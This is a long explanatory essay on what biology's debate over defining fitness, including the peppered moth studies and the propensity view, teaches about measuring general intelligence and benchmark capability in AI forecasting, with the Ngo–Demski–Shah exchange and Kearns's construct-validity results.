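# What biology's debate over defining fitness teaches about measuring general intelligence in AI

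## Fitness, general intelligence and forecasting variables

In biology, fitness is the capacity of an organism, or a type of organism, to survive and reproduce in a given environment. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, one widely used definition of general intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Neither quantity has a value until someone specifies the environments. Yet biologists use fitness to predict which types will spread through a population, and AI forecasters use general intelligence to predict what future systems will be able to do. The question is whether this dependence on environments makes general intelligence useless for forecasting or only limits how researchers may measure it. Biologists have worked with fitness for about a century, so their experience may help answer this question.

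### Natural selection and what fitness is for

Natural selection makes some inherited traits more common because their bearers leave more offspring. In *Fitness*, the philosophers of biology Ramsey and Pence give the usual three conditions for it: individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences (heritability), and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (differences in fitness). Over many generations, selection produces organisms suited to their environments. Before Darwin, the best explanation anyone had for this was a designer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*.

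Biologists use fitness to explain why a type spread (its members were fitter than their rivals) and to predict whether a type will spread. To make the simplest prediction, they multiply each type's current share of the population by its fitness, then divide by the population's average fitness. Suppose dark moths make up 10% of a population and each leaves, on average, nine-tenths as many surviving offspring as a pale one. If colour passes unchanged from parent to offspring and no moths arrive from elsewhere, the expected share of dark moths in the next generation is 0.09 divided by 0.99, or about 9.1%. After twenty generations, it is about 1.3%.

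More elaborate models follow the same pattern. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, describe how theorists assign a short-term ability to survive and reproduce to each type in each environment, and then derive what happens in the long run. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, for example, assigned a new mutation an average of 1 + *s* surviving offspring in a population where everyone else averages one. He derived that the mutation's chance of escaping early extinction is about 2*s*, so long as *s* is small. A mutation with a 5% advantage therefore dies out about nine times in ten, which few people would guess from the 5% alone. (If fitness meant only the number of offspring actually left, explanations that appeal to it would be circular, a worry with a long literature of its own.)

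Biologists can assign fitness to several kinds of thing. In the peppered moth, variants of a single gene produce the dark and pale forms, and one copy of the dark variant is enough to make a moth dark. A biologist might ask about the fitness of the trait (dark wings), of a genotype (two dark copies, or one of each), or of a particular moth. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (Abrams, 2012) argues that natural selection is fundamentally about traits and genotypes, and that the fitness of individual organisms matters only derivatively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers go further and hold that individual fitness values cannot be measured and are useless for prediction. Their opponents answer that biologists sometimes estimate a trait's fitness by studying individuals. Abrams notes that under nearly any concept of fitness, its value depends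 on the environment, whichever of these it is assigned to.

### Dark and pale moths

The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, flies at night and rests by day on trunks and branches, where birds hunt it by sight. Its ordinary form is pale with black speckles. In 1848 a black form turned up in Manchester, and by 1895 it made up 98% of the peppered moths there. Over that period, soot darkened the bark and sulphur dioxide killed the lichens on it. After Britain passed clean-air laws in the 1950s, the black form declined.

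In *Selection Experiments on Industrial Melanism in the Lepidoptera*, the Oxford geneticist Kettlewell (1955) first placed moths on trees and judged from two yards away whether they stood out. On oaks in a polluted wood near Birmingham, 358 of 366 dark moths were hard to see, compared with 17 of 154 pale ones. On lichen-covered trees and rocks on the Devon coast, all 45 pale moths were hard to see, but only 4 of 83 dark ones were. Kettlewell then marked and released 630 males in the Birmingham wood and set traps over the following nights, recapturing 27.5% of the dark moths and 13.0% of the pale. Both forms came equally readily to the two kinds of trap, and neither seemed to wander further than the other, so predation was the most likely cause of the gap. Kettlewell and others also watched a robin and a hedge sparrow take moths off the trunks, mostly the conspicuous ones first. In parallel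 releases in 1955, dark moths were again recaptured more often in Birmingham (52.3%, against 25.0% of the pale), while pale moths were recaptured more often in an unpolluted Dorset wood (12.5%, against 6.3% of the dark).

Critics later objected that Kettlewell had released too many moths at once and had put them on trunks where they might not normally rest. To address these objections, Michael Majerus, a Cambridge geneticist, spent six years releasing 4,864 moths at low density on natural resting places in an unpolluted garden. After Majerus died, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). The daily survival rate of dark moths was about 91% of that of pale moths (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Moths live for several days, so the difference adds up, and Cook and colleagues judged it large enough to account for the local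 decline of the dark form from 12% of trapped moths in 2001 to 1% in 2007. In *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* (2018), Walton and Stevens modelled how museum specimens look to birds and found that pale moths match lichen closely, while dark moths are closer to plain bark in lightness. They also pinned paper moths with pastry bodies to lichened trunks. After 48 hours, an estimated 64% of the pale models and 43% of the dark ones had survived.

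The question "is the dark form fitter?" has no answer until somebody specifies the bark. The dark form is fitter on sooty bark and the pale form is fitter on lichened bark, although the moths are the same in both places. This is environment-relativity, the property of having a value only relative to an environment or a weighted set of environments. It does not make fitness a matter of opinion, because once the bark is specified, the question has a definite answer that other people can check.

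"Birmingham" still doesn't specify an environment precisely enough. Kettlewell's wood contained some birches, which have black patches on light trunks. All 17 pale moths that settled on birch were hard to see, while 29 of 50 dark ones stood out. Kettlewell suspected that pale moths still made up a tenth of the local population because of nearby birch woods. The fitness of either form in that district therefore depends on the mix of trees and on how often moths rest on each. A reference environment is the full set of conditions, with their weights, to which a value refers.

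The moth experiments also measure only part of fitness. Ramsey and Pence divide fitness into viability, which is survival to maturity, and fecundity, which is the production of offspring after that. Recaptures are evidence only of survival, and pastry moths cannot reproduce. Kettlewell mentions earlier breeding experiments in which the dark forms proved hardier for reasons unrelated to camouflage. How well moths survive predation by birds is still good evidence about their fitness on a given bark.

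### Benchmarks and general capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A simple one might be five hundred mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the percentage a system gets right. The score records how one system did on those tasks with the tools and time the testers allowed. People usually want to know the system's capability, meaning what it is disposed to achieve under stated conditions, and the score is only evidence of that. A system that leads on mathematics problems may trail on customer service or software repair, much as a moth that does well on oak may do badly on birch.

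Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best systems all score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that the usual remedy has been to release a harder version. The new version separates strong systems again, but it interrupts the record of scores over time, because nobody can directly compare 90% on the old test with 30% on its replacement.

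One reason to merge many scores into a single claim about general capability is to compare models released too far apart in time for any one benchmark to cover both. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which sets how steeply the expected score rises with capability. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score close to the floor and a model far above it close to 100%, with an S-shaped curve in between. A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the recorded scores. Many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and these overlaps link old benchmarks to new ones.

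The other reason is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including benchmarks of a different kind. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* cites this pattern as the reason for designing the index around a single factor. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the method that reducing capability to one number is an over-simplification. The index's documentation describes a value on its own as abstract and suggests converting it back into expected scores on particular tests.

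METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a rival measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two approaches. The time horizon ties ability to an outside quantity that people can interpret, such as two hours of work. Epoch AI's index gives up that tie, which makes its values harder to interpret but lets it pool many more benchmarks.

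### Goals as well as environments

None of this settles what general intelligence is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), lists about seventy widely varied definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and fellow AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring equated intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it the ability to solve hard problems, and the psychologist Howard Gardner called it the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. Legg and Hutter drew on what the definitions had in common to write their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on them.

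The words "wide range" exclude the specialist. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) points out, Kasparov would still be a formidable player and Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. (The same work turns the informal definition into a mathematical formula.)

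Intelligence so defined is relative to environments, as fitness is, but it is also relative to goals, whereas fitness has one fixed end. Even if we define the fitter organism as the one that better solves the "design problems" its environment poses, any such problem would, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, be "relative to the overarching objective of leaving more descendants". This is true even if a moth doesn't want descendants, because types that leave more of them spread. A biologist who counted something else, such as length of life, would no longer be measuring fitness.

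An AI system has no such goal given in advance. Of two systems working on the same software, one may be better at making it run faster and the other at finding its security flaws, so their ranking can change with the task even when the environment stays the same. Legg and Hutter recognized how much the choice of goal matters, remarking that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

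Their own framework handles goals through a reward, a signal from the environment that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and different environments reward different things, so formally, dependence on the goal becomes dependence on the environment. But people still have to choose what to reward. Whoever writes a benchmark's scoring rule decides what counts as success there, and no process comparable to reproduction has already made that decision.

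### What makes a forecasting variable

A forecasting variable is a quantity whose present value or trend improves predictions of something not used to compute it. In 1924, Haldane assumed that dark moths had risen from 1% or less of the Manchester population in 1848 to 99% or more in 1898, and calculated that they must have had an advantage of about 30%. He derived that figure from the rise, so the figure cannot count as a successful prediction of that rise. Majerus estimated survival by watching which released moths disappeared, so comparing his estimates with the numbers in the traps does test them. Epoch AI reports that its index correlates well with the benchmarks used to compute it, and rightly adds that this is unsurprising. A harder test would be whether the index predicts results on a benchmark it left out, or something other than a benchmark, such as how much paid work a system can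 take over.

Whether a quantity is well defined, whether it can be measured and whether it predicts anything are separate questions, and the answers often differ. The biologist Stephen Stearns, whom Abrams quotes, described fitness as "Something everyone understands but no one can define precisely", and biologists went on measuring it. The fitness of a single moth can be defined as the set of probabilities that it will leave no offspring, one, two and so on, but it is hard to measure because the moth lives only once. Ramsey and Pence point out that a confident estimate would take a large number of similar organisms in similar environments. A saturated benchmark is easy to score, but the scores hardly help predict which of two strong systems will do better on harder work.

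Legg and Hutter report that IQ scores are stable and predict academic performance well, though experts still disagree about whether the tests measure intelligence. An objection to the definition of general intelligence therefore does not by itself rule out using it to forecast, but good forecasts would not show that the scores measure intelligence. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in AI benchmarks of economically useful work. Structural tests, which look at how scores relate to one another, and predictive tests gave conflicting results about which benchmarks were valid.

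## The claim that intelligence is more like fitness than like momentum

In September 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with fitness in an essay on how far mathematics could capture intelligence. (Ngo later worked at OpenAI on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, according to the podcast Manifold.) The essay started a long argument among researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI from causing serious harm. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, they could not agree on what the disagreement was about. One reason is that "intelligence is like fitness" can mean several things, and only one of them would be a problem for forecasters.

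### Ngo's comparison

People ascribe properties to things to describe and predict them. Ngo gave momentum, fitness and intelligence as examples and called all three useful. But momentum has a precise equation, mass times velocity. Anyone who knows a billiard ball's mass and velocity can calculate its momentum without knowing what the ball is made of or who hit it. Physicists can also prove things about momentum, for instance that two colliding balls have the same total momentum before and after.

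No biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, and Ngo did not think this was only because they hadn't found it yet. There is good reason to believe that fitness depends on the organism's entire phenotype (its body and behaviour), its entire genotype and its environment. In the peppered moth, for example, the effect of wing colour on survival depends on the bark, the eyesight of the local birds and where the moth rests, and the hardiness of the dark forms also matters. Defining fitness by the "design problems" that an organism solves does not avoid this difficulty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone then has to say how many such problems there are and how to measure success at them.

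Ngo expected intelligence to resemble fitness in this respect. Ngo called the opposite mindset, in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness", "realism about rationality". People with that mindset find it natural to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, or a single ideal way of making decisions. Ngo associated it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was looking for mathematical principles that would apply to any rational agent.

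Ngo meant the essay to explain a position more than to defend it, but it does contain an argument. The intelligence we know about is messy, whether in human brains, animal brains or artificial neural networks. Ngo conceded that humans cope with many kinds of problems their ancestors never faced, which suggests that something general lies underneath. But animals can also do well in new environments, as rabbits did in Australia, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple formula.

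### A criterion and a model

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, replied that fitness can be defined as the expected behaviour of the number of descendants of an organism or gene. "Descendant" is less exact than momentum, but it is exact enough under normal conditions. Kosoy added that theorists can work out what kinds of evolution are possible, and how they depend on the environment, even though real organisms are complex. Similarly, we expect there to be a fairly simple physics of planets from which we can work out what shapes continents can take, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. In this analogy, a particular brain is like Africa, and the theory of intelligence would be like the physics of planets.

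Ngo answered that one can define intelligence the same way, as expected performance on a broad set of tasks. Ngo had meant that biologists cannot build a model of how fitness works from more basic traits, and a way of measuring fitness does not give them that model.

The difference between a criterion and a model matters beyond this exchange. A criterion specifies what to count. In a race, the fastest runner is the one who crosses the line first, and a judge can apply that rule without knowing any physiology. A model would relate the runner's muscles, stride and oxygen supply to the finishing time, so a coach could use it to estimate how a change in training would affect that time. Counting descendants is a criterion for fitness, and a benchmark's scoring rule is a criterion for success on its tasks. With only these criteria, we can't know how a moth of some third colour would fare, or how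 well an AI system with a new design would score, until somebody tries it.

Kosoy and Ngo also disagreed about how useful an abstract theory would be. Ngo granted that a theory of evolution can show, for example, that species adapt faster to new environments if they reproduce sexually. The equivalent for intelligence might be that agents with more computing power do better in new environments. Ngo thought such conclusions would do little for safety, just as mathematical models of evolution don't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy replied that the bird is a misleading example, because building a better one means modifying a messy system that already exists. People who design cars from scratch rely heavily on mechanics and thermodynamics, especially if they want to rule out explosions too rare to show up in testing. People had used codes since ancient times, but cryptography still had almost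 no theory in the 1930s, and it now depends on theory.

The history of cryptography shows that a messy practical field can acquire a theory late, so the lack of a good theory of intelligence in 2018 was weak evidence that none exists, though this doesn't mean one is coming. Ngo's complaint was about safety, where people want to know how a system works inside. Forecasters need to know less. "More computing power brings better performance in new environments" is of little help to someone trying to make a system safe, but it would be useful to someone trying to predict the next system, particularly if it included numbers.

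### What people can build on fitness

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, later wrote a critical review of the essay. Demski agreed that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, and took the point about environments further. Strictly speaking, an organism has no fitness function to write down, because each individual in effect has its own environment. One animal starts life nearer to food than another, so the two face slightly different selection pressures. But Demski did not think this mattered much. Evolutionary biologists still treat fitness as very important and seem untroubled by the question of how real it is.

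Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that such a loose concept could support much practical work. Shah argued that to learn how antidepressants work, we should study what happens when an animal takes one, even if what makes animals fit is a fascinating question. Demski's counterexample was kin selection, a substantial theory that biologists have built on the concept of fitness. It explains how a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene. Suppose a gene causes its bearer to have one fewer offspring but allows the bearer's full siblings to raise three more between them. Each sibling has an even chance of having inherited the same copy, so on average the gene gains 1.5 copies for every one it loses. The calculation requires numbers for the effects on reproduction, but not an account of how the animals' bodies produce them.

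Shah then dropped the word "real" and proposed a different test. People make complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough that those working on the next one can mostly forget about it. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can assume that the result will be their sum, but in C the programmer also has to remember that a result too large for its allotted space will come out wrong. If every layer brings exceptions like this, people soon lose track of them. Shah concluded that an abstraction can support further layers only if it gives extremely precise and accurate predictions.

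By Shah's own account, fitness can pass this test. A theory can depend on a complicated input as long as people can estimate that input well in practice. Biologists can estimate fitness from data, or they can control the environment and so decide what will be fit in it. They can then make precise predictions with tools such as the Price equation, which another participant had brought up.

This reply shows that fitness, unlike momentum, is very hard to calculate from underlying traits, but it is like momentum in being easy to use, in its case for calculations about populations. If intelligence is like fitness, we should expect a system's capability to be just as hard to derive from its design. We should expect capability to be as easy to use only if there are dependable rules that take measured capability as an input, as the rule for updating a type's share of the population takes fitness.

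Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough to build on in this way, and Demski accepted that this was their real disagreement. *Something like realism about rationality* suggests that Ngo doubted there was a neat mathematical theory to find, whereas Shah doubted mainly that the theory would help make real AI systems safe, because such systems lie several layers above it.

### Ngo's restatement and change of mind

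In response to Demski, Ngo conceded that the essay had confused understanding how something functions with understanding what it is. People can learn the first without knowing the second. For example, they worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that current in a wire is a flow of electrons, and the older knowledge is still enough for most circuits.

Ngo also gave a new account of the disagreement, which he recommended over the original essay in 2020. Its central issue was how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can tell us about the AI systems we are worried about. MIRI's researchers often began with an ideally rational agent. Ngo thought that some concepts stop making sense when extended that far, and again used fitness as the example. Biologists can say that one moth is fitter than another on a given bark, but it is unclear what "perfect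 fitness" would mean. Would a perfectly fit organism live forever, or have infinitely many offspring?

Demski partly agreed, but objected that much of MIRI's work tried to move away from perfect rationality by asking how agents with limited computing power should reason. Ngo replied that if the ideal itself makes no sense, adapting it to realistic agents may not help much.

The restatement threatens forecasting less than the original comparison might seem to. Ngo pointed out that we can call one agent more intelligent than another without believing in a perfectly intelligent one. Extending a trend in measured capability by a year or two requires only such comparisons, between systems of roughly the present kind. Ngo's objection applies fully when someone starts from an ideal agent and infers how a vastly superhuman system would behave, because that inference assumes that the idea of a perfectly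 intelligent agent makes sense.

Ngo later came to endorse something very close to realism about rationality. In a comment on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about the kind of research that MIRI had pursued, Ngo described this as a dramatic change over the previous few years and even wanted researchers to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Ngo also wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, that the principles of agency are "scale-free", which would mean that the same principles apply to a single mind and to a whole society. For that reason, Ngo argued, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI.

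The comparison between intelligence and fitness lost its best-known advocate when Ngo changed position on whether intelligence has a neat theory. That does not refute the comparison, because fitness still has no simple formula and biologists still use it.

### Three claims about fitness and intelligence

This debate involves three claims about quantities like fitness and intelligence. The first, Ngo's original point, is that no simple formula derives the quantity from more basic traits. The second is that the quantity has no value until someone specifies an environment, which Demski extended as far as the individual animal. The third is that the quantity is useless for prediction. Ngo never claimed this, and the essay begins by calling both fitness and intelligence useful, but it is easy to assume that the third claim follows from the other two.

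A quantity can depend on its setting and still be useful. Momentum, for example, has a value only relative to a frame of reference. A 10-kilogram suitcase on a train moving at 50 metres per second has a momentum of 500 kilogram-metres per second relative to the ground and zero relative to the train. Physicists still use momentum to predict collisions. But they have a simple rule for converting it from one frame to another, while biologists have no general rule for converting a moth's fitness on sooty bark into its fitness on lichen-covered bark.

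Fitness needs neither the formula nor the conversion rule. Suppose a biologist mixes two strains of bacteria in a flask, and in five generations the rarer strain grows from 10% of the population to about 15%. Its relative fitness is then about 1.1, meaning it leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the other strain in that flask. If nothing changes, it should make up about 43% of the population by the twentieth generation, which the biologist can check with a new count. The biologist didn't have to derive the 1.1 from the bacteria's genes, and it may be wrong for a flask with a different sugar. Demski would point out that each bacterium has slightly different surroundings, but with millions of bacteria in a well-stirred flask, these differences largely average out.

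An AI system can be in the same position. A company might test one on a thousand of last month's customer enquiries and find that it resolves 80% of them. No engineer could have calculated that figure from the system's design, and it applies only to this company's customers and to the tools the system had. It is still a good forecast for next month if the enquiries stay much the same, but it may be badly off if the company launches a new product.

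So neither the lack of a formula nor dependence on an environment makes a quantity useless for prediction, though each limits its use. Without a formula, we have to measure every new type afresh. This is inconvenient for biologists and a bigger problem for AI forecasters, who often want to know about systems that nobody has built yet. When a quantity depends on an environment, a forecast is only as good as the match between the conditions of the measurement and the conditions that follow. Anyone who argues that general intelligence is useless for forecasting because it depends on environments must therefore also show that this match will usually be poor.

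## Success and the disposition to succeed

A quantity can help predict success only if it is more than a record of that success. Critics of Darwin have long argued that fitness is merely such a record, and a similar complaint applies to many statements about what AI systems can do.

### The tautology problem

In 1864, the philosopher Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest. If the fittest organisms are simply those that leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. This is true by definition and explains nothing. Biologists have sometimes described fitness in ways that invite this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to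 the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm).

Suppose the dark moths in a wood leave 300 surviving offspring, and an equal number of pale moths leave 200. The dark moths had higher realised fitness, which is the number of offspring actually left. If a biologist explains the 300 by calling the dark moths fitter, and means only that they left 300, the explanation repeats the count. For fitness to explain this year's count or predict next year's, it must be a property the moths could have had even if the count had been different.

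### Scriven's twins

In 1959, the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined identical twins with the same bodies and the same environment. A bomb or a falling tree (usually lightning in later versions) kills one twin, who is childless, and the other goes on to have children. It would be odd to call the survivor fitter, since the twins differed only in luck. But if they were equally fit and left different numbers of offspring, then fitness can't be the number of offspring left.

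In *Fitness and the Twins*, Sober (2019) accepts this conclusion but not the argument for it. If one twin was on a mountain top when the lightning struck and the other was at the bottom, they had different chances of survival. Even if they stood shoulder to shoulder, the small difference in position may have mattered, and evolutionary theory does not settle whether they were in "the same" environment. Biologists don't need an answer, because they mostly study the fitness of traits, which usually have many bearers. Each bearer's life is like a single coin toss. If someone tosses a thousand coins once each, the share of heads will usually be within about three percentage points of the coins' average bias, even if each coin has a different bias.

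Sober therefore argues from populations instead of twins. Two types of bird might be equally good at surviving and reproducing, yet one might leave more young this year by luck. Biologists call the resulting change in the population drift. Since drift can happen without a difference in fitness, a trait's fitness is not the average number of offspring its bearers actually leave. This argument seems safer than Scriven's because it doesn't require anyone to judge how fit two particular individuals were.

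### Fitness as a propensity

If fitness is not the number of offspring left, what is it? Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, answered that it is a propensity, a tendency to produce certain outcomes with certain probabilities, whether or not they occur. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to them, *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* if *x* has a propensity greater than 0.5 to leave more offspring than *y*. Suppose a dark moth on sooty bark has a 60% chance of leaving more offspring than a certain pale moth. The dark moth is then the fitter of the two, even if a bird eats it tomorrow. (The definition needs repairs for cases where the number of offspring varies a lot.)

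Fragility works the same way. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking. If we drop a glass tumbler and a steel one and only the glass one breaks, its fragility helps to explain the difference, even though we define fragility by what happens to things when we drop them. The explanation isn't empty, because fragility depends on the material's structure, which we can study without breaking anything. Defenders of the propensity view conclude that critics were wrong to demand a definition of fitness that mentions neither its causes nor its effects. On their view, "the fitter organism leaves more offspring" is no longer true by definition and is often false. The theory now implies only that the fitter organism will probably leave more.

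Some philosophers objected that the propensity definition explains too little. According to *Fitness as a Function*, a sugar cube's propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense" and at best points to an explanation. *Fitness and Explanation* (1988) adds that the principle of natural selection remains "virtually analytic", or nearly true by definition, under the propensity definition. If we should expect one organism to leave more offspring than another, it will probably leave more.

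Both objections are right about the general principle, but biologists rarely rely on that principle alone. They make claims such as "dark moths are fitter than pale ones on sooty bark", which could easily have been false. Even the statement that the sugar dissolved because it is soluble has some content. It rules out the possibility that somebody swapped the cube, and it implies that the next cube will dissolve too, which a forecaster can use without knowing any chemistry. Millstein (2016), *Probability in Biology*, helps to make claims about fitness testable by defining it as an ability based on heritable physical traits, in a particular environment and population, over a stated number of generations. Anyone who calls a moth fit in this sense must therefore be prepared to name the traits responsible and the period.

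### Fitness as a statistical summary

Other philosophers deny that the fitness in biologists' equations causes anything. In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) distinguish "vernacular fitness" from "predictive fitness". Vernacular fitness is the overall competitive advantage that an organism gets from its traits. It lets us say that one organism is better equipped than another, but it has no numerical value. Predictive fitness, the quantity in the equations, is the expected rate at which a gene or trait will become more common relative to its rivals.

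Matthen and Ariew compare predictive fitness to the expected return on an investment. An expected return of 5% is the investment's growth, estimated and projected into the future. Things like profits and dividends cause that growth, and the expected return does not. In the same way, predictive fitness measures evolutionary change without causing it. They argue that calling it a propensity makes little difference, because explaining why a trait tends to spread is the same task as explaining its expected spread.

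Matthen and Ariew also deny that selection and drift are separate forces that add up, as gravity and air resistance do. If a fair coin comes up heads twice in four tosses, the explanation is the coin and the way someone tossed it. If it comes up heads four times, which happens one time in sixteen, the explanation is the same, with no extra force called chance. They argue that evolutionary theory leaves out the details of individual deaths in order to find what changes the probabilities. So if an animal with poor eyesight walks off a cliff, or lightning kills one with better eyesight, the theory does not attribute the first death to selection and the second to drift.

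Rosenberg and Bouchard (2005), in *Matthen and Ariew's obituary for fitness*, answer that "predictive" fitness is rarely predictive. Biologists often choose among several statistics after seeing how the population changed, so the one they choose naturally fits the data.

Their other argument concerns failed predictions. Suppose biologists estimate from past counts that two types leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, and the next generation comes out at 5 to 5. The estimate may have been wrong, this generation may have been unusual, or both. Older counts cannot show which, because they may have been unusual too, and so may the counts before those. Rosenberg and Bouchard conclude that biologists need some way to assess fitness without counting offspring. For this they propose ecological fitness, which is how well an organism's traits deal with the problems its environment poses.

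This argument is strongest for small populations. If the true chance is 70%, ten offspring will split evenly between the two types about one time in ten, so luck is a reasonable explanation for an even split. With a thousand independent births, luck would essentially never produce one. A large sample can rule out luck, but to learn whether the old estimate was mistaken or the environment has changed, we have to look at the organisms and their surroundings. Kettlewell did this with the peppered moth by judging how well each form matched the bark before he counted recaptures. His judgments gave a reason to expect the recapture rates to reverse in a cleaner wood, which the Birmingham counts alone could not have given.

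Forecasters don't need to decide whether fitness is a cause. An expected return is useful to an investor even if it causes nothing, and a growth rate that has held steady for fifty generations is a sensible guide to the next five. But someone who knows only the rate won't know what might change it.

### Scores and capabilities

The tautology problem also arises in AI. Suppose a company calls its system good at mathematics because it scored 90% on a benchmark, and then explains the 90% by the system's mathematical ability. If the ability is just the score, this is as empty as explaining the 300 young moths by saying there were 300 of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A capability differs from a score in the same way that fitness, on the propensity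 view, differs from a count of offspring.

AI researchers can estimate a propensity to succeed more easily than biologists can. Biologists don't clone a moth a hundred times to estimate its fitness, but a tester can easily run the same AI system on the same task a hundred times from the same starting point. If the system succeeds 70 times, 70% is a reasonable estimate of its propensity to succeed in those conditions.

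Repeating a test removes luck, but not errors that recur on every run. One such error is contamination, which happens when test questions get into a system's training data. The system can then memorise the answers, and its score will be too high however often the tester repeats the test.

Poor elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting a system to show what it can do, through clear instructions, suitable tools and enough time. A system may fail because it put the right answer in the wrong format, or because it had no calculator. Kearns cites several studies in which seemingly trivial changes, such as rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Kearns's own data come from a leaderboard that scored multiple-choice questions by the letter to which the system gave the highest probability. Every system therefore gave an answer,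 but none could write out intermediate steps. A system that could have solved a long logic puzzle by writing out its steps might score no better than chance.

So high and low scores call for different checks. A system that scores well on questions it cannot have seen can do at least that much, but if it scores badly, we know only that it did not succeed under those conditions. We can't conclude that it lacks the ability, just as we can't conclude that Scriven's childless twin was infertile.

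### A test of construct validity

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they study how the answers to many questions relate to one another. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns compared three ways of doing this for language models, which are AI systems that produce text. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks included detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

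The first approach, the latent factor model, comes from psychology. In its basic form it is

B = LF + E

where B is the table of scores, F contains each AI model's level on a few hidden factors, L contains the weight of each factor in each task, and E is error specific to each task. If one task has confusing instructions, the damage can go into E instead of distorting the estimate of ability. But this approach takes no account of the size of the AI model.

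Size matters because of scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from increasing a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data and computing power in the right proportions. The second approach, observational scaling laws, compresses many scores into a few "capabilities" and predicts performance from these instead of size. It in effect sets E to zero, so it counts the quirks of a task as part of the capability. Kearns's own approach, the structured capabilities model, combines the two. The number of parameters influences the hidden capabilities, which influence the scores along an S-shaped curve, and each task keeps its own error.

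The simplest latent factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and rose with the number of parameters. Kearns's structured model instead found three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had mostly been a stand-in for size. However, a version that used the S-shaped curve but ignored size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The thesis therefore supports Kearns's explanation much less strongly than it supports the finding that the number of factors depends on the statistical assumptions. The measures of fit were also inconclusive, because the versions without size fitted slightly better overall, while those with size did better on two indices that penalise complexity.

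Kearns then tested how well each approach predicted high scores on each of the 19 tasks. The approach estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, learned how they related to the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). Much of that difference came from a single task about sequences of events. Without it, the averages would be about 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for observational scaling laws.

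The result for size alone is more informative. Predicting from size alone gave the largest error on all 19 tasks, so an AI model's scores on 18 tasks contain information about the nineteenth that its size does not. We would expect this if scores reflect dispositions that carry over from one task to another, but not if each score were only a record of one test. But all the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so some of what carried over may have been skill at that format. Kearns also warns that the tasks are contrived and may not resemble real work.

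### Defining general AI by its effects

Some people try to avoid these difficulties by defining advanced AI by its effects on the world. "Transformative AI", for example, usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term can be useful for naming an event and asking when it will happen, but the forecast that transformative AI will transform society is true by definition. If a very capable system appeared and life went on much as before, the system would not count as transformative.

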